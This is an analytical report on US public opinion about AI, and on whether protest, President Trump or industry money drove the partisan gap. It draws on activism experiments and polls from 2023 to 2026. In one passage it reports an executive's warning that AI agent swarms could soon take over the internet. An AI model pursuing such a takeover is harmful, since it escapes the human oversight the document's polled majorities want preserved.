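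Environmental attitudes became stronger, as the study's title says, but people became more divided about activism. Media coverage may be one reason. In the experiment, reports from different media sources moved people's support for activism, and their intention to take part, in different directions. British newspapers often have clear political leanings, so coverage could divide supporters of different parties if they read different papers. But polarization over activism is different from a partisan gap on climate policy, and people in the experiment read reports that researchers gave them rather than choosing their own.

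Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a newer study that improves on this by using a broad sample of real coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest from the two years up to October 2025. They then drew 100 at random, with widely read ones more likely to be chosen, and showed them to British adults. Random selection matters because a researcher who writes or picks the news report can make a protest look as reasonable or as irritating as they like. The effects on environmental opinion were mixed but mainly positive.

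### The activist's dilemma

In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described what they called the activist's dilemma, in which the tactics that get a movement noticed often make people dislike it. In six experiments, people learned about either moderate or extreme protests. Extreme protests, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, were harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

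In six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of them they also supported its cause less. They tended to see the tactics as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the activists and less willing to identify with them. This happened with animal rights and anti-Trump protests, and also with anti-abortion protests.

The effects depended little on people's ideology or their prior views on the issue. Disruption therefore seems to reduce support for a movement on both sides, which is a different danger from the partisan split that worries people about AI. If a blockade of an AI company's offices annoyed Democrats and Republicans equally, both would become less sympathetic and the partisan gap would stay the same.

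The evidence is less clear on how often dislike of activists spreads to their cause. The American experiments found that it usually did. In Britain, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after most of a wave of disruptive climate protests in spring 2022. Support for climate policies did not fall. According to Streyczek, survey experiments on disruptive protest have had mixed results.

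One possible explanation is that the two kinds of study measure different things. In the experiments, everyone heard about the movement and only its tactics varied. Outside experiments, disruption also changes how many people hear about the cause. Suppose a quiet march reaches 2% of the public and wins over 10% of those it reaches, while a blockade reaches 60% and wins over a net 2% of them. The march gains the support of 0.2% of the public and the blockade gains 1.2%, even though the blockade wins over a much smaller share of the people it reaches. But if the blockade put off slightly more people than it won over, its larger audience would make the loss larger.

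A movement can survive being unpopular if voters still want the policy it asks for. The March for Science and the London protests both divided people more over the activists or experts than over the issue itself. If AI protest works the same way, Republicans could dislike the marchers and still favour a treaty. But opponents of a bill could present it as the marchers' bill, which is much easier once people have strong feelings about the marchers.

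### The missing experiment on AI protest

No published experiment appears to have shown people a protest about AI risk and reported the results by party. The studies of protests for other causes leave three possibilities open: AI protests have no lasting effect, they change Democrats' views but not Republicans', or they turn Republicans against the people warning about the risk.

Polling around real marches is unlikely to decide between them. The crowds are small, and few of the people interviewed in a given week will have heard about a march. Even in Germany, where Last Generation held hundreds of blockades and the survey was very large, the estimates for the group were too imprecise to be much use. An experiment avoids this problem by showing participants the protest.

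The experiment needs at least three groups, with people assigned to them at random:

- One group reads a news report on an unrelated subject.
- Another reads a report of a warning from AI researchers, with no mention of protest.
- A third reads the same warning in a report about a peaceful march.

The experiment needs a group that reads the warning without a march. If researchers compared the march report only with the unrelated report, they couldn't tell whether readers were reacting to the protesters or to hearing that AI might escape human control. A fourth group could read about a blockade, to test the activist's dilemma. Real articles, sampled as in Vandeweerdt's study, would be better than invented ones.

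Everyone would then answer questions about how dangerous AI is, whether they support a specific policy such as a treaty, how much they trust the researchers, and what they think of the protesters. They should also say which party they think the protesters support, to show whether the march acted as a party cue. Varying who the marchers appear to be would need another experiment.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose about half of each group agrees with a statement, and researchers want to know whether reading about a march, compared with the warning alone, widens the partisan gap by *d*. The comparison involves four sets of people, Democrats and Republicans who read each report. With *n* people in each set, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual level of significance, *d* must be about 2.8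 standard errors, so

*n* = (2.8 / *d*)²

For a change of five percentage points, *n* is 3,136, or about 12,500 people in all. Detecting a five-point change in average opinion takes a quarter as many people, which may be one reason so many studies of protest report only an average.

If researchers also asked people the same questions a week or two earlier, and the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, they would need only about half as many people. That would be roughly 1,600 in each set, or 9,600 across all three groups and both parties. This is large for a survey experiment, but much smaller than the surveys used to study the Floyd protests.

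The Republicans' answers would be the most informative. If Republicans who read about the march were less worried about AI than those who read the unrelated report, that would be a backlash and would strongly support the worry about protest. If they were just as worried as Republicans who read only the warning, but thought less of the researchers, the result would resemble Motta's.

Republicans who read about both the warning and the march might also be more worried than people who read nothing about AI, but less worried than people who read only the warning. Protest would then make the warning less persuasive to Republicans, but still be better than no warning. Whether to march would depend on whether journalists would report the warning without a march.

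The researchers should question everyone again after two weeks and three months, since the effects of protest often fade. They should also publish their planned comparisons before collecting data, because with two parties, three reports and several questions, some differences will look significant by chance.

Even a large experiment of this kind would test only how voters react to the march itself. It would not measure how senators, presidents and broadcasters respond to a real march, and their responses could divide the parties even if the march did not.

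## Do Republicans and Democrats still share concern about AI?

On most questions pollsters asked in 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. But most Republicans still thought that AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it. The two parties had become almost equally concerned only in 2025. Until then, Republicans had been more worried.

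### How the parties came level

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Since 2023, the share had fallen from about 59% among Republicans and risen from 46% among Democrats. In 2021, it was 31% among Democrats and about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

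Pew's June 2025 survey found the parties about equally concerned because Democratic concern was rising, Republican concern was falling, and the survey came at about the time they crossed. Republicans had been 13 points more concerned than Democrats in the summer of 2023, and by June 2025 Democrats were one point more concerned. If that trend had continued, Democrats would have been about ten points more concerned by September 2026. A straight line through two surveys is a crude forecast, but the trend alone could explain a gap of that size in late 2026.

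*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the latest figure for the whole public, with 52% more concerned than excited in June 2026. That share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. The parties may still have shifted since 2025, because a 13-point gap between them disappeared between 2023 and 2025 while the total barely moved.

In 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally uneasy about AI, but they already disagreed about whom to trust to regulate it. In March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

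### Questions asked more than once

The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who repeated the same question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 with answers from 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, taken four months apart with mostly the same respondents.

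| View | Dates | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 → June 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% | Republicans by 13 → Democrats by 1 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 → February 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | Republicans by 1 → Democrats by 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 → February 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | Republicans by 16 → Democrats by 13 |
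| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March → June–July 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | Democrats by 24 → Democrats by 22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | February–March → June–July 2026 | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | Democrats by 7 → Democrats by 5 |

Confidence in the government shifted the most, but that shift may have the least to do with AI. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to have more confidence in a government run by their own party. The change in attitudes to AI companies is harder to explain this way. Republicans and Democrats distrusted the companies equally in 2024, then moved in opposite directions by six or seven points each.

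Axios found a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap also widened for other companies involved in AI, including Nvidia and Meta, but not for Anthropic, whose score differed by only one point between the parties. Anthropic also ranked far above OpenAI overall. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

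The Annenberg surveys show little change between late winter and summer. The gap between the parties on regulation went from 24 points to 22. That change is well within the margin of error, which is roughly seven points either way because each survey included only about 500 Republicans. The five-point rise in Republican demand for regulation could also be chance.

Party mattered much less to people's expectations of harm than to their views on regulation. In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. The gap was wider by age, with 47% of people under 30 expecting a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 or older. It was wider still by AI use, with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expecting a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users.

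### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, when it was prominent in the news. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether safety or innovation should come first. Its results sheet names no pollster, so the poll deserves less weight than the others.

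Two earlier YouGov polls are useful for comparison. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) shows how Republicans and Democrats answered when asked whether AI could threaten human existence, and YouGov (2026) asked in May whether AI was moving too fast.

| Date | View | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | WIOD | 75% | 78% | 3 points, Republicans higher |
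| May 2026 | AI development is moving too fast | YouGov | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| September 15–16, 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The rows use different questions or come from different pollsters, so the last column doesn't show that the gap grew from three points in the opposite direction to 22 or 24. Almost anyone can agree that AI could "someday" pose a threat, even without giving it much thought, but calling the risks "very serious" takes more conviction. The 29% excludes Republicans who think the risks are somewhat serious.

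The safety question and the YouGov question on risk were asked within a week of each other, but their partisan gaps differ by 17 points. Someone could cite one result to show that concern about AI was still bipartisan and the other to show that it had become partisan.

### What divides the parties and what does not

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave those answers. The parties also agreed about promoting innovation, though only about half of adults rated it that highly. The environment mattered more to Democrats. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving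 too fast* (2026).

This agreement about human control is the result most closely related to AI risk, and it's encouraging for anyone who wants a law. But when people are asked about priorities, they can call everything important without having to choose. Democrats and Republicans can also share a goal but disagree about whether AI threatens it. They agree about protecting workers, yet in Annenberg's summer survey 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs.

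The partisan gap in concern about AI's effect on the environment may have grown. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago energy research institute EPIC, reports a 2025 poll in which Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about this effect, the smallest gap for any industry in the poll. A year later, Annenberg found that 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought AI's effect on the environment would be negative, a 21-point gap. The questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

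Majorities of both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the gap between the parties is 22 points, as wide as the one on pace. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* wrongly says the gap on regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". It quotes an Annenberg analyst, Shawn Patterson Jr., who says that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue" because majorities across the spectrum share it, which is true of the majorities but leaves out the gap.

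The wording may also make regulation look more divisive than it is. Asking whether "the government" has done too little invites people to judge the current administration, so some Republicans may have been defending the president. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September about a more specific measure, independent safety standards for AI companies, and 86% of respondents supported it. Support that high limits how far the parties could have split. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, at least 65% of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone else did too.

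Slowing AI development is more divisive, at least when a question mentions the risk of falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down if that might mean falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to consider keeping the lead important. Goddard gives no percentages by party, so the size of the difference is unclear, but its direction matches the AP-NORC result on competition with other countries.

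This should trouble campaigners for a pause more than the gap on regulation. A Republican can think that AI might kill everyone and still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to keep developing AI. A treaty that also bound China would in principle remove that objection, but none of these polls included a question about one.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls published a week apart in September differ on which party has the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a tie given the margin of error. Democrats led on every other issue in that poll, including the economy and immigration. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a "significant advantage" for the Democrats on AI.

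The AP-NORC poll suggests why such results are unstable. When people could answer that neither party would do a good job, 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Many voters who name a party in other polls probably have little faith in it on AI.

Republicans also had not united behind their president on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his overall job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Rothschild describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and says Trump attacked the so-called doomers online that same week. Even so, 73% of Republicans in the poll put safety ahead of innovation. Fewer Republicans would be undecided about their own president's policy if party cues on AI were as clear as they are on climate change.

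### Did agreement depend on a low profile?

In the Annenberg surveys, 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in February and March 2026, and 76% had in June and July. This is an imperfect measure of salience, because people can hear a lot about a subject without thinking it important.

AI seems to have gained much of its prominence as a political issue later. Rothschild wrote in mid-September that fears about AI had "burst into the open in recent days" after warnings that it could be disastrous. By early October, according to Fortune, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and data centers had become prominent in major election races. In the exit poll that followed, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Annenberg did not start asking about attention to AI until February 2026, and the exit poll asked a different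 question, so their results can't be combined to measure the rise since late 2025.

The gap between the parties hardly changed when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made AI hard to avoid in the news. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and by roughly as much among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it used different wording in 2021, so these changes are approximate. They suggest that the parties' agreement did not depend on AI getting little attention. Zaller's model predicts that greater attention won't push the parties apart on a subject if leaders have not taken sides on it.

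The events of 2026 don't fit the claim very well either. The 12-point gap in confidence in AI companies and the 24-point gap on regulation both existed by March, six months before fear of AI dominated the news, so the events of September can't have caused them. The crowds, speeches and arguments of the autumn could have widened the gaps, but pollsters would have to ask the same questions again to show that.

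Some of the apparent loss of agreement between Republicans and Democrats may come from a change in poll questions. Pollsters in 2025 often asked about AI in general, and people could share a vague unease without deciding who was to blame or what to do. As AI became a subject of legislation and election campaigns, pollsters asked more about companies, regulation and China, which were already sources of disagreement.

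### AI compared with climate change

Pew's climate question and Annenberg's AI question are similar enough to compare because both are about whether the government should do more than it has.

| Subject | Democrats who want more from the government | Republicans who want more from the government | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, March 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |
| AI regulation, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

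Democrats answer the questions about AI and climate in much the same way. Nearly all of the difference is among Republicans, who are almost twice as likely to want more government action on AI as on climate. A Republican senator who supported an AI bill would side with most of the party's voters, which is not true of a climate bill.

The partisan gap on AI is about as wide as the one on whether schools should require childhood vaccines. It is also close to the 25-point gap that Gallup found in 2006 on whether the effects of global warming had begun, nine years after the parties had been almost level. The climate gap later doubled. The AI gap could widen too, but the comparison isn't enough to predict that it will, because Republican leaders have not adopted a single position on AI.

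AI also had the smallest partisan gap of any issue when Annenberg's first survey asked whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, the Democrat he beat in 2024, would have handled various issues better. According to ScienceBlog, the gap was 65 points on AI, 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. About a quarter of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have done roughly the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and it shows how quickly a question about AI becomes partisan once it names two presidential candidates.

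### Has Republican concern fallen?

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the poll that bears most directly on AI risk. The share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, leaving a 17-point gap. The poll compares ideological groups rather than parties, but ideology and party overlap heavily.

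Republican concern has declined on other questions. Republicans became less uneasy about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025, and less distrustful of AI companies between 2024 and 2026. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 46% of Republicans thought AI would have a positive effect on their own lives and 28% thought it would have a negative one. These answers don't contradict the steady level of concern about extinction, because someone can look forward to using AI and still fear what it might become.

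Republican support for regulation has not visibly fallen. It was 53% in Annenberg's first survey and 58% in the second. Rasmussen found in September that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. A large drop in Republican support would probably have lowered that total, unless support among other voters had risen enough to offset it.

Polls on the pace of AI development offer the strongest evidence of a possible backlash among Republicans. In May, 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, and in late September 54% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly. The figures for Democrats were 77% and 76%. Taken at face value, Republican concern about pace fell by 14 points over a summer that ended with Trump's attack on the doomers.

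But the two polls differ in method as well as date. YouGov interviews people who have volunteered for its online panel, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and interviews some members by telephone. The answer options also affect the results. When Pew asked about pace in February, 63% of people said too quickly and 16% said they weren't sure. In YouGov's published results, 71% said too fast and almost no one was undecided. Leaving out Pew's undecided people would raise its figure to 75%, so the way a pollster treats them can change the result by 12 points even if no one's opinion changes.

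The polls also define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters, while YouGov reports independents separately. Committed supporters of the two parties are usually further apart than leaners, so YouGov's gaps would tend to be wider than Pew's. As with abortion, a party's figure can also change when people switch parties without changing their opinions.

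None of this fully explains the change in views on the pace of AI. A difference in method that affected everyone equally should have lowered the Democratic figure too, but that figure barely moved, so some of the Republican drop may be real. If YouGov repeated its May question and again found about 68% of Republicans saying AI is moving too fast, the drop would be a difference between pollsters. A result near 54% would mean that Republicans had started to turn away from one of the protesters' main concerns just as the public began to pay attention.

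## What has moved the parties apart on AI: protest, politicians or industry?

The main AI marches of 2026 could not have caused the gaps between Democrats and Republicans on AI that pollsters found that February, because the marches came later. By February, President Trump had spent a year siding with AI companies, and the industry had begun to fund election campaigns. Both are more likely causes than protest, though their effects are hard to separate.

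### Opinion before the parties took positions

In the weeks before the American election of November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Parties in those countries gave the subject little attention in their platforms and on social media. The Republicans did promise in their platform to repeal President Biden's order on AI, but few voters would have known where either American party stood.

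Among respondents who read no political message, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Most knew little about the technology, and only 24% could pick the correct description of how a chatbot works from three options. Demand for intervention was high in all three countries, despite their very different party systems.

The other participants first read an invented politician's statement about AI and jobs. An optimistic statement lowered the share who wanted intervention by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The statements mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view, and the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. So in late 2024, a politician's warning about AI could persuade people on the left and the right, at least when the politician was invented. The effects on policy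 views had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed some of the same people about two months later.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarization, but by this they mean that people shifted toward a balanced petition over an optimistic or a pessimistic one, not that the gap between parties narrowed. Their survey was also about jobs rather than AI risk. It would still be worth repeating in all three countries. If Americans had since divided by party and Germans and Italians had not, American leaders would be a more likely cause than anything about AI itself.

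### What came before each shift

The table lists polls beside the events that came before them. The first two rows are from Pew. The third is from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults. The fourth is a poll by the progressive group Navigator Research, reported in *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025). The fifth is an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reproduced, and the last is from YouGov.

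| Date of poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Events beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI | 46% | 59% | 13 points, Republicans higher | ChatGPT comes out; PauseAI begins |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 point | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order on AI |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 points | Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws; Trump's AI Action Plan |
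| December 4–8, 2025 | There should be more regulation of AI | 63% | 59% | 4 points | Republican leaders in Congress try again to block state laws |
| February 27–March 3, 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | 23 points | Trump's order against state AI laws |
| September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points | Marches in San Francisco; executives call for a slowdown and Trump rejects it |

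The gap seems to open between early December and early March. The change of question may explain much of the jump, though the timing also fits Trump's order against state AI laws, which he signed on December 11, three days after Navigator finished interviewing. Navigator found that 49% of voters had a favourable view of AI. In the NBC poll, no more than 33% of any party's supporters, or of independents, were positive. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that far in three months, so the two polls probably measured different things.

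The parties also differed more in December than their answers to the question on regulation suggest. Favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 17 points among Republicans and by two points among Democrats.

Pew's question about confidence in AI companies is a more reliable guide, because Pew asked it in both 2024 and February 2026. The gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. But a lot happened between the two surveys, including a change of president, and the surveys alone can't show which events widened the gap.

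Timing is more useful for ruling causes out. The marches of 2026 can't have caused what Pew found in February. PauseAI had been protesting since 2023, and Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025, so an early backlash against protest is possible. It is unlikely, though, because few Republicans can have known that PauseAI existed. The group had only five active local groups in the United States in 2025, according to *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald.

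It is also unclear whether Republican opinion shifted before or after the change of president. Pew's surveys are from 2023 and 2025, so Republican concern might have started falling before Trump returned to office. If so, an alliance with AI companies would have looked safer to him, and the change in opinion would be partly a cause of his policy.

A difference in AI use seems unlikely to explain why the parties have moved apart. People who use AI heavily are much less negative about it, so Republicans could have become friendlier by using it more, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found almost no difference in use between the parties. In its summer survey, 17% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats used AI almost every day, while 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats never used it.

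### The president and the companies

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces the administration's AI policy. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight and told agencies to plan for continued American dominance. Six months later, the AI Action Plan included proposals to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. An order in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. These policies gave Democrats a reason not to trust the companies, while giving Republicans a reason to trust them if they already trusted Trump.

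Anthropic provides a rough test of that idea because it quarrelled with the administration. Axios reports that the company infuriated officials early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards that stop its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In the Axios Harris Poll that spring, Republicans thought much better of OpenAI than Democrats did, but the two parties' ratings of Anthropic were about the same. If the parties disagreed only about AI as a technology, the two companies should have had similar partisan gaps.

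Following the president can't fully explain Republicans' ratings either. If Republicans had copied Trump's view of Anthropic, they should have rated it much lower than Democrats did, but they didn't. Perhaps most of them never heard about the quarrel, and Anthropic simply didn't get the approval that came with being on the president's side. The two companies also differ in fame and products, so comparing them is suggestive at best.

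The administration did not reliably support the industry. In June 2026 it used export controls to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity protections. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also took the opposite side from Trump in a dispute. If Trump's approval raised OpenAI's standing among Republicans, its lead among them should be smaller in the next Axios Harris Poll.

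### State laws and campaign money

The parties largely agreed at the start of the fight over state AI laws. In 2025, ninety-nine senators voted to drop a ban on such laws. Republican leaders then tried to add one to another must-pass bill and failed again. In December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order made it clearer where each political faction stood. They also think it exposed a conflict within Trump's movement between its populism and its efforts to win over technology companies.

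Opponents of the ban also gave party cues. In a poll, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, described blocking state laws as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed, and asked whether Democratic leaders should work hard to stop it or seek a compromise with Trump. This wording fairly described the party leaders at the time, but it left out the Republicans who had helped defeat the ban a few months earlier. A campaign that talks this way in public teaches Republican voters that the ban is their side's idea.

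The industry also began to spend on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to the Miami Herald article, the industry has given super PACs hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

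Activists and interest groups have changed parties' positions before by influencing who wins nominations, as they did on abortion. Leading the Future has enough money to try this on AI. But both it and its opponents support candidates from both parties, so their spending could just as easily sustain pro-industry and pro-regulation wings within each party. Most fossil-fuel money, by contrast, went to one party.

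There is also no good evidence yet that the spending changed what voters think about AI. Super PACs often attack a candidate over whatever issue will hurt most, and voters can watch the ad without learning that AI companies paid for it. The spending more plausibly affects politicians, who may keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target, which would weaken the cues voters take from their parties.

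### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow AI progress. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Garekar, Amodei thought that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Altman and Elon Musk said on the day the essay was published that they shared his concerns, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft showed support.

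Politicians took positions almost at once. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on September 13 Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", without saying who they were. The next day he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that China would overtake the United States if Congress rushed to regulate.

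Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive, acknowledging that AI has risks, but he compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse (ABC News, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for action to slow AI development and cited the executives in support.

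So within about two days, voters heard Democratic and Republican leaders disagree about AI risk itself. But the Republicans differed among themselves. Trump denied the danger, Johnson objected to the remedy, and Vance and Sacks distrusted the people proposing it. A Republican could agree with Vance and still think AI might escape human control.

Protesters had very little to do with this. Trump was responding to executives, and Jeffries cited those executives as his authority. That month's Stop the AI Race rally was tiny. Trump did post about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which may have included protesters, but he was in a much larger dispute at the time.

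If Republican concern about the pace of AI did fall between May and late September, Trump's rejection of a slowdown fits the timing far better than a small rally does. But nobody can separate the effect of Trump's reply from that of Amodei's warning, because almost everyone who heard one heard the other within days.

Trump does not seem to have persuaded the country on AI. In a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Only about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. People who doubt their own party on AI have less reason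 to adopt its position.

### Politicians who don't line up by party

Members of Congress had been working together across party lines on AI for some time. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced AI submit their systems to a federal testing programme. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by the consultancy Penta Group, collects later examples. In June 2026 Hawley and the progressive Democrat Elizabeth Warren signed a letter demanding that data centers disclose their energy use. The same month a House committee passed an AI security bill by 29 votes to none.

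Some of these alliances favour the industry. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which is meant to keep the United States ahead of China, has two Democratic sponsors, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republican ones, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn is hard to classify, because she helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025 and then proposed a large federal bill whose full title includes a pledge to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

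Penta Group warns that joint letters and early votes are easy, and that the coalitions behind them may break up when they turn to enforcement. This caution is reasonable, because agreeing that a company should publish its electricity bill doesn't commit anyone to supporting an AI treaty.

Critics of AI outside the mainstream of Congress are just as mixed politically. They range from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator who votes with the Democrats and complains that Congress has barely discussed what AI will do to people. They also include Humans First, a conservative group led by a former Tea Party organiser.

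Most Trump voters also disagree with his policy. In a Politico poll from May 2026, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted it to impose strict rules or at least set broad principles.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey of almost 6,200 people, some in a national sample and the rest in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Trump voters in the Republican-leaning states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI, and less likely to support candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating it. Voters in general agreed more with Hawley's statement that AI is a threat, and with Pope Leo XIV's that AI must serve human good, than with praise for AI from the investor Marc Andreessen.

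The institute openly opposes the ban on state laws, and its summary gives which way Trump voters leaned but not by how much. Protecting children is also about the most popular promise a candidate can make. Trump voters might have leaned the other way on a question about slowing frontier AI that mentioned China. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Republican voters were following a clear instruction to leave AI companies alone.

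Republican leaders disagree about AI, which is one reason to expect less polarization than on climate change. But far more voters hear President Trump than hear Hawley or Blackburn, and Republicans running for re-election may find it easier to drop the subject than to contradict him.

### Data centers

Local protest can make part of the AI industry unpopular, as opposition to data centers shows. In December 2025, according to Russell and colleagues, most voters had heard little or nothing about plans to build new ones. Asked about a data center in their own community, 36% were in favour, 32% against and 32% unsure. Republicans favoured one by a margin of 15 points, while Democrats opposed one by five points.

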